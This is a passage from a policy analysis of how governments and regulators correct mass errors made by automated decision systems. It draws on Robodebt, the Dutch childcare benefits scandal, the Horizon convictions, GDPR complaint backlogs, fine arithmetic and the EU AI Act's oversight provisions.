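Paying people from a list fails anyone who should be on it but isn't. The Raad van State's *Dienst Toeslagen moet meer informatie geven over bestaan ‘Opzet/Grove Schuld’-kwalificatie bij hersteloperatie* (2026) summarises a second ruling of 25 November, about a woman who believed that the department had given her this label over childcare benefit. The department refused her compensation because its systems contained no sign of the label, and she had no way to check. The Council of State decided that the department need not hand over her entire debt-collection file. But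 if the file shows that officials refused her a payment plan for some other reason, the department must produce that information. If it finds nothing, it must show which systems it searched and how. It has ten weeks to investigate and decide again.

The United Kingdom used a bulk remedy for criminal convictions, which are harder to undo than debts. Horizon, the Post Office's accounting software, had reported shortfalls that did not exist, and courts had convicted hundreds of post office operators of theft, fraud or false accounting. The Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act 2024 quashed the convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland that met a few general conditions, such as the type of offence, its date and whether the branch used Horizon. Nobody had to apply or show that the software had caused their shortfall.

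The Act may have cleared some people who had stolen money, but re-examining each case would have taken years, and many of those affected were old. The Act left out convictions that the Court of Appeal had already considered, so a person who had appealed early and lost could be worse off than one who had never appealed.

### Where the €6.9 billion went

The recovery operation had cost about €6.9 billion by the end of 2025, of which parents had received just over €1.7 billion through the quick test and the full assessment. Much of the rest also reached families or cleared their debts. The table gives the main items that can be worked out from the ministry's figures. The amounts for children, former partners and SGH settlements are the number of payments multiplied by the average or fixed sum.

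| Item | Approximate amount by the end of 2025 |
|---|---|
| Payments to parents after the quick test or full assessment | €1.7 billion |
| Debts to public bodies that the government cancelled | €1.06 billion |
| Payments to children | €0.8 billion |
| Private debts that the government paid off or refunded | €0.22 billion |
| Additional damage through SGH | €0.1 billion |
| Penalties for late decisions | €0.06 billion |
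| Payments to former partners | €0.05 billion |

These add up to about €4 billion, although the cancelled debts may not all count towards the €6.9 billion. The remainder includes other damage payments, help from municipalities and the cost of running the operation. The government has budgeted about €4.3 billion for the years from 2026, and expects to spend 55 per cent of it on additional damage, 20 per cent on other payments and support, and 25 per cent on running the schemes. If running costs had taken the same share in the past, they would have come to about €1.7 billion, as much as parents received through the quick test and the full assessment.

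The most individualised steps are expensive for the number of people they help. The committee that advises on objections will need almost €30 million in 2026. It closed 2,098 cases in 2025, so at the same pace each case will cost about €14,000, nearly half of the flat payment. Cancelling public debts requires no hearings, which helps explain why the government could do it for 99 per cent of the parents who had them.

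### A mistaken assumption in parents' favour

The recovery operation has also made repeated errors. UHT paid most parents late but did not always add the interest the law requires. To correct this, it prepared a partly automated process to calculate and pay the interest, similar to refunding a faulty debt.

Another mistaken assumption affected who counted as harmed. The department had no reliable record of the letters it had sent in files that staff handled by hand in the CAF investigations, and in 2020 officials assumed that the same was true of mass mailings. So if the department had cut a parent's benefit because she had not answered a letter, and she said the letter never came, UHT believed her unless it could find a copy. Some staff warned that so many letters were unlikely to have gone missing, but the policy stayed.

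In the summer of 2024, UHT learned of a log of letters sent and replies received, which the department was still using every day. Government auditors later found the log reliable. Palmen told parliament that if UHT had used it earlier, it might have reached different conclusions about whether some parents had been harmed and how badly. She could not say how many parents this affected, because finding out would require a full reassessment of each case. A parent whom UHT had believed about a letter may also have had another valid ground, which nobody examined because one ground was enough.

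The government decided not to reopen these cases, and parents keep the money unless they knowingly gave false information or knew they had no right to it. UHT will use the log when it decides objections, so parents who object now may face evidence that nobody used against earlier parents. This is unequal, and taxpayers will never know what the assumption cost them. But to correct it, UHT would have to reassess thousands of parents one by one and send some of them another demand for repayment.

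## What can a regulator with a fixed staff do about a million identical violations?

In January 2025 the Dutch government had the equivalent of 2,320 full-time workers repairing the damage from one faulty rule. Ireland's privacy regulator, the Data Protection Commission, had 295 staff at the end of that year. They supervise how organisations across Ireland use personal data and take the lead across the European Union on the large technology firms based there. If a program wrongs a million people overnight, the regulator still has the same budget for the year.

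Privacy regulators are a good test case for this problem because most automated decisions about people use personal data, and EU law gives everyone the right to complain to these regulators.

### More complaints, almost the same budget

The Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) records 16,160 new cases, 45 per cent more than in 2024. A case is any contact that needs more than a first reply, so the figure includes requests for advice. Funding rose by less than 4 per cent, to €29.12 million. Staff closed 11,734 cases, 12 per cent more than the year before, but ended the year with about 4,400 more open cases than they had at the start.

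Formal complaints take longer. In 2025, 3,385 cases reached that stage. Staff closed 2,569 complaints that year, but 1,691 of those dated from earlier years, so they finished only about a quarter of the new complaints by the end of the year.

The largest group of complaints in this backlog, 42 per cent, came from people who had asked an organisation for their own data and were unhappy with the response. The regulator found that most of these disputes had begun as something else, such as a quarrel with an employer. No mass error caused the backlog. These disputes are separate harms, and each needs its own inquiry.

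Suppose one program wrongs a million people. If one in 2,000 complained, the rate at which Robodebts reached the tribunal, the Irish regulator would receive 500 extra complaints, an increase of 15 per cent on its 2025 total. If one in 100 complained, it would receive 10,000, which would take nearly four years to handle at its 2025 pace.

The Dutch Data Protection Authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) is in a similar position. It wrote in its annual report for 2024 that complaints had waited longer than was desirable and that it had been able to do too little research on its own initiative. Formal complaints rose by 93 per cent in 2025, to 5,077, according to *Dutch data protection authority complaints report 2025*, a summary by the law firm Linklaters. The authority also received 6,052 tips and had more trouble replying on time.

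A letter published by the Dutch campaign group Privacy First (2025) describes a complaint that took more than four years to decide. In June 2020 the letter's writer asked the authority to act against the way sellers of international train tickets used passengers' data, and the authority decided in August 2024. Few complaints probably take that long, but if this one was sound, the practice harmed passengers throughout that time.

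### The duty to handle every complaint

Article 57 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, requires an authority to handle each complaint and investigate it "to the extent appropriate". The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) has explained in two cases how much freedom this gives the authority.

The first case concerned a German savings bank where an employee had looked at a customer's data several times without permission. The customer wanted the authority to punish the bank. According to the CJEU's press release on the judgment, *Personal data protection* (2024), an authority does not have to impose a fine or use its other corrective powers for every breach. It may refrain, for instance, if the organisation has already taken the necessary measures itself.

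In the second case, an Austrian had sent the national authority 77 similar complaints about different organisations in 20 months. According to the campaign group noyb's *Austrian data protection authority slammed by CJEU* (2025), the authority had limited people to two complaints a month. An authority may refuse "excessive" requests or charge for them, but the court ruled that a large number of requests is not enough to make them excessive. According to Arthur Cox's *A summary of 2025's key CJEU data protection judgments* (2026), the authority must also establish that the person had an abusive intention.

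The exception for excessive requests applies to a person who complains too often, so it doesn't help an authority when a million customers each complain once about the same program. The authority can decide how deeply to look into each complaint, but the customers are within their rights and it can't turn them away. The Irish regulator formally rejected or dismissed only 53 cases in 2025.

A busy authority can still save time by settling complaints informally. It explains the rules, reminds the organisation of its duties and closes the file when the complainant is satisfied. The Irish regulator considers this often the best outcome for the individual, and it recorded 163 such settlements in cross-border cases in 2025, 41 per cent more than in 2024. Informal settlement is sensible for scattered errors, but when many people suffer an identical harm it has the same effect as the Robodebt department's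 decision to cancel Masterton's debt. A backlog pushes the regulator towards the remedy least likely to reveal a repeated error.

### What a repeated error costs the company

Suppose a company's billing program wrongly takes €100 from each of a million customers, €100 million in all. Five hundred of them claim €1,000 each, and the company pays them €500,000. A 25 per cent chance of a €4 million fine from a regulator adds an expected €1 million. The company's total expected cost is €1.5 million, or 1.5 per cent of what it took.

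Most companies do not set out to cheat their customers. But an honest company that would never count the €100 million as a benefit saves only €1.5 million by preventing the error, apart from avoiding damage to its reputation. The law gives it little financial reason to spend more than that on testing the program.

The violation stops being profitable when

C + pS ≥ G,

where C is the cost of individual claims, p is the chance that the regulator acts, S is what the company must then pay, and G is the gain. With C at €0.5 million, p at 0.25 and G at €100 million, S would have to be at least €398 million. The table compares several possible penalties.

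| What the regulator imposes if it acts | Amount | Expected cost, including claims | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed fine | €4 million | €1.5 million | 1.5% |
| Fine of €50 for each person affected | €50 million | €13 million | 13% |
| Fine of 4 per cent of a €2 billion turnover | €80 million | €20.5 million | 20.5% |
| Repayment to everyone, plus the fixed fine | €104 million | €26.5 million | 26.5% |
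| Fine of €400 for each person affected | €400 million | €100.5 million | 100.5% |

The GDPR caps fines for a large company at 4% of its worldwide turnover. In this example, a fine at that cap would deter only a company with a turnover of about €10 billion, because the cap depends on the company's size and not on the harm. A smaller company could make the same error and face a ceiling of €20 million. Fines per person do grow with the harm, but €400 per person would look excessive if the program had taken only €2 from each.

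Repaying everyone would fully compensate the customers, but it is a weak deterrent because three times out of four nobody orders it. The company would still expect to keep €73.5 million. Even with the €4 million fine added to repayment, the regulator's chance of acting would have to rise to about 96 per cent before the error became unprofitable. Finding more errors therefore matters as much as punishing them more harshly, and regulators who spend their time on a queue of complaints find fewer.

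### Two fines on the Dutch tax authority

The calculation assumes that an organisation keeps its gains and pays its own fines. A government department does neither in the usual sense, and the Dutch Data Protection Authority has fined one twice.

The first fine followed the authority's 2020 finding that the benefits department had used parents' nationality unlawfully. The authority had planned to announce a sanction that autumn, but the Dutch trade magazine Computable reported that the authority missed the deadline for lack of staff. In November 2021 it imposed a fine of €2.75 million for three violations. According to the Dutch Ministry of Finance, which did not contest the fine, the authority raised the penalty for two of the violations because they were discriminatory. The authority also took into account that the department had misled it. After two tip-offs in 2017, the authority was told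 on the department's behalf that the department held no data on second nationalities. The department corrected this only in April 2019.

The second fine, €3.7 million in April 2022, was for a list of people the tax authority suspected of fraud. The list held information on at least 244,273 people and 30,000 business owners, much of it wrong or out of date. The fine was about €13.50 per person listed. The two fines together equal less than 0.1 per cent of the recovery operation's cost up to the end of 2025.

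The ministry accepted this fine too. But the tax authority had already shut down the list in early 2020 and the risk model that July, so the fines could only discourage new violations, and there are reasons to doubt that they did much. When a ministry pays a fine, one part of the state pays another. In Ireland, for example, privacy fines go to the central exchequer, which also funds the departments. The officials who designed the system lose nothing, and the taxpayers who bear the cost include the people on the list.

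*Onderzoek naar RAM en de 'met RAM vergelijkbare systemen'* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, July 2025) reported on RAM, an older tool that let tax inspectors select people for checks by almost any characteristic, including nationality. The data protection authority thought a firm sanction would have been fitting but imposed none, because the violations were more than seven years old. The tax authority had never registered the tool, as the law required, so supervisors had not known to look at it. Tax staff made roughly 500,000 selections with it over 20 years, and only 1,170 of the resulting files survived, so most people it harmed will probably never receive compensation.

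RAM went out of use before either fine, so its shutdown doesn't show whether fines work. The regulator also checked six similar systems that were still running and, more than three years after the second fine, asked the tax authority to phase out two of them as soon as possible. One showed almost everything the tax authority knew about a person to 18,000 employees.

By March 2026 the tax authority had improved, but the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Herbeoordeling privacyorganisatie van de Belastingdienst* (2026) still found a considerable number of problems in how it organised privacy protection, many of them about who was responsible for what. The improvements are easier to link to close supervision than to the fines. In December 2024 the regulator urged the tax authority to define its privacy staff's responsibilities, and in April 2025 the tax authority's top managers adopted a document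 outlining them. The fines alone did not make the tax authority comply within four years, though nobody can know how it would have behaved without them, and ministers called the first one very painful.

### One investigation for everyone affected

An own-motion investigation lets a regulator examine the system itself instead of individual complaints. Suppose that examining a complaint takes 10 hours and investigating the system takes 5,000. Examining 500 complaints would take as long as the investigation but would correct only 500 cases, while the investigation could correct a million.

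The largest recent example in Europe is the Irish regulator's inquiry into TikTok, which it opened on its own initiative. In April 2025 it found fault with the company's transfers of European users' data to China, fined it €530 million and ordered it to suspend the transfers (Data Protection Commission, 2026). The decision concerned all European users without any of them having to complain. These fines made up 46 per cent of the €1.146 billion that all Europe's privacy authorities imposed that year, a total reported in PPC Land's *EDPB 2025 annual report* (2026).

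Such investigations are expensive and do not always settle the matter. The Irish regulator completed four large inquiries in 2025 and faced more lawsuits from companies over its cross-border inquiries. Within months of the TikTok decision, the regulator opened a second inquiry because the company had found some European data on servers in China.

Measuring output also gives regulators a reason to prefer individual files. Tilburg University and Berenschot's *Evaluatie Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens* (2025) found that the Dutch data protection authority could measure its output, such as complaints closed and fines imposed, but not its effect on people. A regulator that counts output this way records 500 results when it closes 500 identical complaints, but only one when it completes an investigation that makes those complaints unnecessary.

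#### Choosing cases by their reach

An authority that must accept every complaint but may decide how far to investigate can spend most of its time on complaints about problems that affect the most people. The Dutch authority considers the impact on society and whether the problem is structural. After a complaint about Arriva, a public transport company, it examined the cameras in the company's buses and found that Arriva may not film drivers permanently at their fixed workplace. Arriva had to adjust the cameras and rewrite its rules and staff instructions. One complaint therefore led to a change for all the drivers, though their number may not have been the reason the authority chose to investigate.

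People whose complaints get less attention can object and go to court. The Dutch authority had a record 83 new appeal cases in 2025, 73 per cent more than in 2023, and each one takes time away from larger investigations. The person who filed the train-ticket complaint also asked the authority for its criteria for setting priorities, and it refused. Publishing clear criteria would probably make an authority's choices easier to defend.

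Ranking cases by the number of people affected also works poorly when a small group suffers badly. The 964 Australian job seekers whose payments the government unlawfully cancelled would rank far below a website's two million visitors who could not refuse a cookie. A sensible ranking would multiply the number of people by the harm to each, but a regulator doesn't know that harm before it investigates.

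#### Complaints on behalf of a group

Article 80 of the GDPR lets people authorise a non-profit organisation to complain for them. In May 2018, as the regulation took effect, the French digital rights group La Quadrature du Net complained about Google to the French authority, CNIL, on behalf of about 10,000 people. Noyb filed its own complaint. In January 2019 CNIL fined Google €50 million, mainly because the company had not properly informed users about personalised advertising or obtained valid consent to it.

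The authority received thousands of people's shared grievance as a single legal argument prepared by specialists. This partly answers Edwards and Veale, who thought in 2018 that asking overburdened individuals to coordinate their challenges was unlikely to succeed. Here the organisation coordinated them instead. But an organisation can do this only where it already suspects a common fault, and the 10,000 people received no money because the fine went to the French state.

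#### Sorting complaints by cause

The Dutch authority received more than 400 complaints and tips about cookies and other tracking software in 2025. It sent over 200 warning letters to organisations whose cookie banners broke the rules, rather than mediating in each case. Linklaters gives no figure for how many corrected their banners. More than 400 other complaints came from a single data breach at Clinical Diagnostics, a laboratory that processed samples for the national cervical cancer screening programme. Those complaints were easy to recognise as related because the breach was in the news.

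A faulty rule that nobody has reported on is harder to find in the complaint files. The Irish regulator publishes its complaints by the right at issue, such as access or erasure. That helps it write guidance, but a thousand people wronged by one program might complain under different headings. To see the pattern, staff would have to record the organisation and system that produced each decision. They could get most of this information by asking complainants for the type of letter they received and its reference code.

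### Complaints that chatbots help to write

Regulators in several countries attribute part of the recent surge to AI chatbots. The Law Society of Ireland's *Gen AI drives surge in data complaints* (2026) quotes Paul McDonagh-Forde of the Irish regulator as saying in May 2026 that contacts in the first months of the year were 60 per cent above the 2024 level. The Irish Examiner's *Surge in complaints to Data Protection Commission as people use AI* (2026) describes people pasting both their prompt and the chatbot's answer into the complaint form, and reports that the regulator is on course for more than 20,000 cases in 2026. If staff close as many cases as in 2025, the backlog will grow by more than 8,000 in a year.

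Complaints rose most sharply at the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions use personal data. It received 2,725 complaints in 2025, up from 555 in 2024, and linked the increase to AI tools. Many were about private companies or national authorities, which are outside its remit. Most were inadmissible, according to Agence Europe's *European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) reports a sharp increase in complaints*.

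The European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, received nearly 3,500 complaints, 54 per cent more than in 2024, and said chatbots were sending more people to the office. The office opened 492 inquiries, a rise of only 19 per cent (The Brussels Times, *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role*).

Chatbots cannot explain all of the rise in complaints to data protection authorities. Complaints rose by 64 per cent in Spain, according to apd.cat's *The AEPD registered 30,931 complaints, 64% more* (2026), but by only 10 per cent in France, according to Digital Watch's *CNIL reports record complaints and data breaches*. People in both countries have the same chatbots. Large data breaches and differences in how authorities count and filter complaints probably account for some of the gap.

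The Irish figures give a rough idea of what the extra contacts contain. In 2024, about 24 per cent of cases became formal complaints. In 2025 there were 5,069 more cases but only about 720 more formal complaints, or one for every seven extra cases. The regulator warns that chatbots often produce inaccurate or invalid requests. But staff thought these 720 or so complaints were worth examining, and some of the people who made them might not have complained without a chatbot's help.

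Chatbots could help people challenge repeated errors. A person with a puzzling debt letter can now ask one whether the calculation looks right and get a draft complaint a minute later. If chatbots had raised the complaint rate for Robodebt from one in 2,000 to one in 100, there would have been nearly 8,000 cases instead of about 400. Handling them separately would have overwhelmed the tribunal, but sorting them by cause would have made them very hard to dismiss as isolated mistakes.

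Chatbots also make the sorting harder, because they give unrelated complaints the same wording and legal citations. A program that grouped complaints by similar language might put together people whose only connection was using the same chatbot. Facts the chatbot did not invent, such as the agency's name, the date of its letter and how it calculated the sum, are more reliable clues.

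## Which rules and powers act on the system instead of the single case?

Staff who sort complaints by cause may see that a program is wrong. To correct it for everyone, somebody also needs power over the program itself, such as the power to order that it be changed or withdrawn. Three American law professors supplied much of the theory behind such powers.

### Fairness as quality control

In *Bureaucratic Justice* (1983), Jerry Mashaw studied the US disability benefits programme, which decided more than a million claims a year. He thought a programme of this size should mainly aim to carry out what the legislature wanted, accurately and at a reasonable cost. In his view, claimants would then gain more from good management, including routine accuracy checks, than from extra hearings. Lawyers tended to ask for more hearings because they thought claimants would get justice if an impartial judge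 heard each of them.

The agency in the earlier example decides a million cases and gets 20,000 wrong. If one in 2,000 of the people it wronged appeals and wins, appeals correct ten decisions. Cutting the error rate from 2 per cent to 1.9 per cent through better management would prevent 1,000 wrong decisions.

However, quality control needs a standard for correct decisions, and the agency usually sets it. The two agencies behind Australia's job-seeker cancellations checked their decisions against an unlawful policy.

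In *Technological Due Process* (2008), Danielle Citron argued that automated benefits systems blur two procedures that American law keeps separate. When an agency makes a rule, the public can comment in advance, and when it applies the rule, the affected person can ask for a hearing. Programmers who translate a policy into code can alter it, and the altered rule then decides every case even though nobody announced the change. In Colorado, programmers had put more than 900 incorrect rules into the state's benefits system. Citron's proposals included testing the software, opening it to outside scrutiny and recording which rules produced each decision.

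Such a record would have made the Robodebts easier to find and correct. But Citron mainly worried about errors in translating policy into code, and Robodebt's code did what the department wanted.

In *Binary Governance* (2019), Margot Kaminski argued that individual rights and oversight of whole systems depend on each other. Audits and impact assessments can find patterns that no single person sees, but they mostly take place between the organisation and its regulator. Unless individuals can demand explanations and challenge results, the overseers may hear only the organisation's side.

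In 2017, Australian officials withheld from the ombudsman legal advice that cast doubt on Robodebt. A tool that works only when officials are candid would have failed in that case too.

### One recall for every car

An American driver whose brakes fail can report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the road safety regulator. The agency will not settle her dispute with the dealer, but its staff read her report alongside others about the same make, model and year, and can open an investigation if they see a pattern. If there is a safety defect, the manufacturer must notify the owners of all affected cars and repair the cars free of charge. This covers owners who never noticed a problem, and nobody has to decide each case separately.

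This procedure works well for cars because each has an identification number that shows its model and year. A benefits agency could label its decisions similarly by recording the program version and method that produced each one.

Manufacturers must also report safety defects they find themselves, but General Motors reported a faulty ignition switch too late. The switch could slip out of position on the road, which cut the engine and disabled the airbags. The company recalled 2.6 million cars in 2014, about a decade after its engineers first learned of trouble with the switch, and its compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths. NHTSA staff had considered investigating in 2007 and 2010 but decided against it both times. General Motors had also improved the switch without changing its part number, which made the faulty cars harder to identify. An engineer working for a bereaved family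 discovered the change by comparing an old switch with a new one.

Robodebt recipients had payslips as evidence, just as the family had the switch. A regulator that worked like NHTSA could have picked 50 complaints in January 2017, asked those people for their payslips and compared the program's figures with what they had earned. It would not have needed legal advice to see that a student with no job had not earned A$500 a fortnight. The ombudsman concluded that the debts were accurate on the information available to the department, which did not test the figures against people's actual earnings. Even with the right finding, the ombudsman could not have ordered the equivalent of a recall.

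Correcting faulty benefit decisions is in one respect easier than recalling cars, because an agency can correct a debt from its own files, while many owners never take their cars in for the repair. But a recall repairs only the defect. A driver injured by faulty brakes still has to claim for her injuries, just as the Dutch parents had to claim separately for lost homes and jobs.

### Checks, registers and samples

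Several other tools also act on a whole system. They differ in what sets them off and who holds them.

| Tool | What sets it off | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Check before launch | A plan to introduce or change a system | Usually the agency that wants the system |
| Public register | A system goes into use | The agency makes the entry and anyone can read it |
| Sampling of decisions | A regular schedule | The agency's quality staff or an outside auditor |
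| Incident report | The operator learns of serious harm | The operator, which reports to a regulator |
| Order to suspend a system or delete a model | Evidence of a breach or a serious risk | A regulator or a court |

A check before launch is the least burdensome of these measures because nobody has been harmed yet. But the 2014 test of income averaging, in which more than 95 per cent of the debts were wrong, did not stop Robodebt. The people who run such a check often want the system to go ahead, and in this case they could also keep the result secret. If the law had required them to publish it, they would have had to explain the error rate even if they had hidden the legal advice.

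Caputo proposes a dossier for each AI system that an American agency uses. It would document the system's purpose, tests, monitoring and versions, and courts would examine it as part of the record. An update that in effect amended a rule would need a new procedure. Judges would defer to agencies that had audited their systems against set standards. Because one audit can support many decisions, the cost of oversight would grow more slowly than the number of cases.

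The rule on updates might have required another review when HMRC moved the payroll check to the end of its child benefit exercise. It probably would not have caught the Australian job-seeker cancellations, which happened because the software wasn't updated when the law changed. Deference to audits is the riskier part of the proposal. An auditor who accepted the Australian department's reading of the Act could have certified that Robodebt calculated averages perfectly, and a court might then have been slower to question the scheme. Courts should defer to audits on whether a program follows a rule, but much less on whether the rule is lawful.

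Public registers are already in use. Caputo reports that American federal agencies listed 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory, 445 of them "high-impact". A register fails when an agency leaves a system out, as the Dutch tax authority did with its selection tool RAM, or describes it too vaguely. If a register had described Robodebt as a program that compares reported income with tax records, readers would have had no reason to worry. An entry stating that the program divides a yearly income total by the number of fortnights would have let any welfare lawyer check the method against the Act, whatever the department's own lawyers had advised.

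The American food assistance programme SNAP has long used sampling. Each month the states pick households at random and recalculate what they should have received, using interviews and other evidence besides the original file. Federal staff recheck some of these cases, and states with persistently high error rates can owe the federal government money. The fresh evidence matters most, because without it reviewers would only repeat the original decision.

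Checking even a tiny sample of debts against payslips would have exposed Robodebt. If 95 per cent of averaged debts were wrong, as in the 2014 test, an auditor who checked ten would have had a 99 per cent chance of finding at least eight wrong. Officials could not have prevented this by hiding legal advice, as long as the auditor worked outside the department and published the result. Rare errors are much harder to catch. If an error affects 964 cases in a million, a random sample of 1,000 has only a 62 per cent chance of including at least one.

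Stewart argues that people affected by a decision should also have a right to test the system by submitting altered facts and seeing whether the result changes. The organisation would not have to disclose how the system works. In high-risk areas, a licensed representative would run the test for the person. Suppose a Robodebt recipient had submitted the same yearly income but moved her job from the first half of the year to the second. The averaged debt for each fortnight on benefit would have stayed the same, even though the Act bases benefits on when people earn their money. This test would have worked no matter how much officials were hiding, but she would first have had to suspect that the debt was wrong.

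### Reporting harm and stopping the system

Incident reporting puts the duty on the organisation most likely to know that something has gone wrong, but that organisation can choose to keep quiet. The Australian agencies took about two years to tell the ombudsman about income apportionment. Incident reporting would have done least against Robodebt, because officials who concealed legal advice about the scheme were unlikely to report it. Reports from people with nothing to hide are more promising. The tribunal's formal notice about seized tax refunds began with a member of its registry staff who had no part in the seizures.

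An order to suspend or delete a system can stop the harm even when the operator refuses to cooperate. In December 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, announced a settlement with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose facial recognition system had wrongly identified customers as shoplifters. It banned the company from using the technology for security for five years and required it to delete the images it had collected and the algorithms built from them. But Rite Aid had stopped using the system in 2020, so the order came too late to help the customers its staff had followed or accused.

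Deletion makes sense for a trained model, which may carry the fault in its data into every later version. Deleting a formula such as Robodebt's would achieve little, because anyone can write "divide by 26" again. A temporary suspension would have been far more useful there. In March 2017 the ombudsman's office held two contradictory legal opinions. An authority with the power to pause the scheme until a court ruled would not have needed to know which opinion was right. A mistaken pause would only have delayed the collection of valid debts.

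### What the EU's AI Act adds

The AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, contains most of these tools. Its strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI that decides on welfare benefits or scores people for credit. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act to delay the start of those rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, they start on 2 August 2028.

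The chapter on incidents, corrections and complaints kept its original application date of 2 August 2026, according to the amended text in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, but much of it has little effect yet because it depends on the postponed definition of a high-risk system.

| Provision | What it does | Who can start it | When it takes effect for benefits and credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 27 | Requires an assessment of the impact on fundamental rights before first use | Public bodies and some companies that use the system | 2 December 2027 |
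| Article 73 | Requires a report of a serious incident | The provider, which developed or supplied the system | 2 December 2027 in practice |
| Article 79 | Allows an authority to have a risky system corrected, withdrawn or recalled | A national authority | August 2026, but most duties it can enforce start in December 2027 |
| Article 85 | Allows a complaint about any breach of the Act | Anyone | 2 August 2026 |
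| Article 86 | Gives a right to an explanation of the system's role in a decision | The affected person | 2 December 2027 in practice |

An individual can therefore only complain or request an explanation. According to Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, the organisation that used the system must answer the request and describe the main elements of the decision. The explanation may help one person understand her case, but it does not correct the decision or the system.

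A complaint under the AI Act is closer to a driver's report to NHTSA than to a complaint under the GDPR. SpringLex's *Article 85 Right to lodge a complaint with a market surveillance authority* requires authorities to take complaints into account when they supervise the market and to handle them under their own procedures. The person who complains may get nothing, but an authority with a fixed staff can pool a thousand complaints about one program and investigate the program.

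The authority's order can then cover every copy of the system. Under the European Commission's *Article 79*, the operator must correct all the systems concerned that it has made available in the EU. If it does not, the authority must take provisional measures, such as restricting, withdrawing or recalling the system. The Commission's *Article 82* also lets an authority act against a high-risk system that complies with the Act but endangers fundamental rights. That power would have been useful in the Dutch affair, where judges for years considered the all-or-nothing rule lawful.

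Incident reporting is a weaker part of the Act. According to SpringLex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents*, the provider must report as soon as it establishes a likely causal link between the system and the incident, and no later than 15 days after it becomes aware of the incident. The definition of a serious incident, which the European Commission (2025) reproduces in draft guidance, includes indirect harm and can cover breaches of fundamental rights. But *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* (2024) notes that the threshold for "serious" is hard to apply uniformly. A provider that looks at wrong debts of €300 one at a time may decide that none of them is serious, even if there are 100,000.

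Impact assessments have a similar weakness, because the organisation that wants to use the system writes its own. The 2026 amendments let it refer to the assessment it already made under data protection law, and require the EU's AI Office to produce a questionnaire for these assessments. This saves duplicate work, but it could turn the assessment into a form that staff fill in after they have decided to launch.

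The AI Office gained strong powers to supervise AI that a company has built on its own general-purpose model, with some exceptions, and AI in the largest online platforms. It can investigate on its own initiative or after an individual's complaint, inspect premises and order a company to preserve documents. A company that breaks its obligations can face daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of its average daily turnover. The office can close a case by accepting binding commitments, but may reopen it if the company's information was incomplete or misleading. It can also recover its enforcement costs from a company that broke the rules, so a large case need not use up a fixed budget.

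These powers were designed for companies that hide things, and they could have helped an ombudsman facing the Robodebt departments. But national authorities, not the AI Office, supervise a welfare ministry that merely uses such a system, and many were not ready in the summer of 2026. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* lists only five countries that had fully notified the Commission of their contact points, and notes that the final guidance on serious incidents was still missing. By October, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a page its research service keeps up to date, standards bodies had published just one of the technical standards meant to show companies how to comply.

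The high-risk rules generally apply to existing systems only if their design changes significantly after the rules take effect, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A benefits agency that introduces a model in December 2026 could use it for more than three and a half years before it had to meet those rules, which is only a little less time than Robodebt lasted.

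The Act would probably not have covered Robodebt. It covers systems that infer how to produce their results, and its preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, such as Robodebt's division by 26. The Act would have covered the Dutch risk model, which learned from past applications, but not the all-or-nothing rule that ruined the parents. It would also not have covered the systems behind the mass errors in Michigan and Britain, so a law about AI misses the type of system that has so far caused most of the known damage.

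### Australia after Robodebt

Australia's reforms concentrate on tribunals. Earlier tribunal rulings against averaging had not changed the outcome for other recipients. The Administrative Review Tribunal replaced the old tribunal on 14 October 2024. The Act that created it requires it to publish decisions that involve a significant conclusion of law or have significant implications for government policy or administration.

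Publishing important tribunal decisions would have done more against Robodebt than any of the other Australian changes. Terry Carney's ruling of March 2017 would have been public while the ombudsman was still investigating, and officials could not have kept it out of view by declining to appeal. Journalists and welfare lawyers could have quoted it in every later case. Publication would not have helped people who already had debts based on averaged income, and it still depends on someone at the tribunal recognising an important decision among thousands.

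The new tribunal also has a Guidance and Appeals Panel for cases of wide importance. Other members must have regard to the panel's guidance decisions on similar issues, so one ruling can prevent the kind of split that Robodebt produced. However, the law restricts access to the panel in social security cases, which would have included Robodebt appeals. The department also usually takes no part in the first tribunal review. This makes the hearing less intimidating for the recipient, but nobody is there to defend the rule, so a flaw in it may not come up.

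Parliament also revived the Administrative Review Council, which had stopped work in 2015. According to the Council's *Social security inquiry Issues Paper*, the government had first proposed a single tribunal review for benefit cases, as in most of the tribunal's work, but the final legislation kept two. A Senate committee recommended that the Council examine these provisions in light of Robodebt. The Council began its inquiry in May 2025 and took submissions until 26 September. It asked whether the limits on the panel were appropriate, how the department's absence affected first reviews, and why some people never challenge a decision. The last question matters most for repeated errors, because better reviews don't help people who never reach the tribunal.

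Agencies also need to learn from the cases they lose. The Royal Commission found that neither Robodebt department had a system for reviewing tribunal decisions and raising the important ones with senior officials. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024) examined four agencies whose decisions make up almost 96 per cent of the tribunal's new cases. None had a public, agency-wide plan for learning from the tribunal, and only two identified an internal one. Agencies sometimes left the work to fairly junior lawyers and treated each ruling as relevant only to its own case.

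The ombudsman recommended that agencies publish a commitment to learn from tribunal cases and train staff to use the new tribunal's powers to escalate important ones. Senior executives should also get a quarterly report on trends, the tribunal's overturn rate, and the number of cases settled or withdrawn. The report should include settlements because an agency can use them to avoid a ruling, as the government tried to do when it cancelled Madeleine Masterton's debt.

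In 2017 such a report would have shown executives that the tribunal was rejecting averaging in most cases. The department's chief counsel had already learned of Carney's ruling from Bundy's summaries, and it made no difference. Regular reports help executives who do not know about a problem, but they would have been much less use against executives who knew and wanted the scheme to continue, unless the agency also had to publish the figures. The ombudsman's guide recommends publishing the commitment but sending the figures only to staff.

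Besides better tribunals, the Royal Commission recommended that the government consider a single legal framework for automated decisions, under which agencies would make their business rules and algorithms available to independent experts. It also recommended a body with the power to monitor and audit such systems. An outside auditor with the formula and a few payslips would have found the flaw in Robodebt without help from the department's lawyers.

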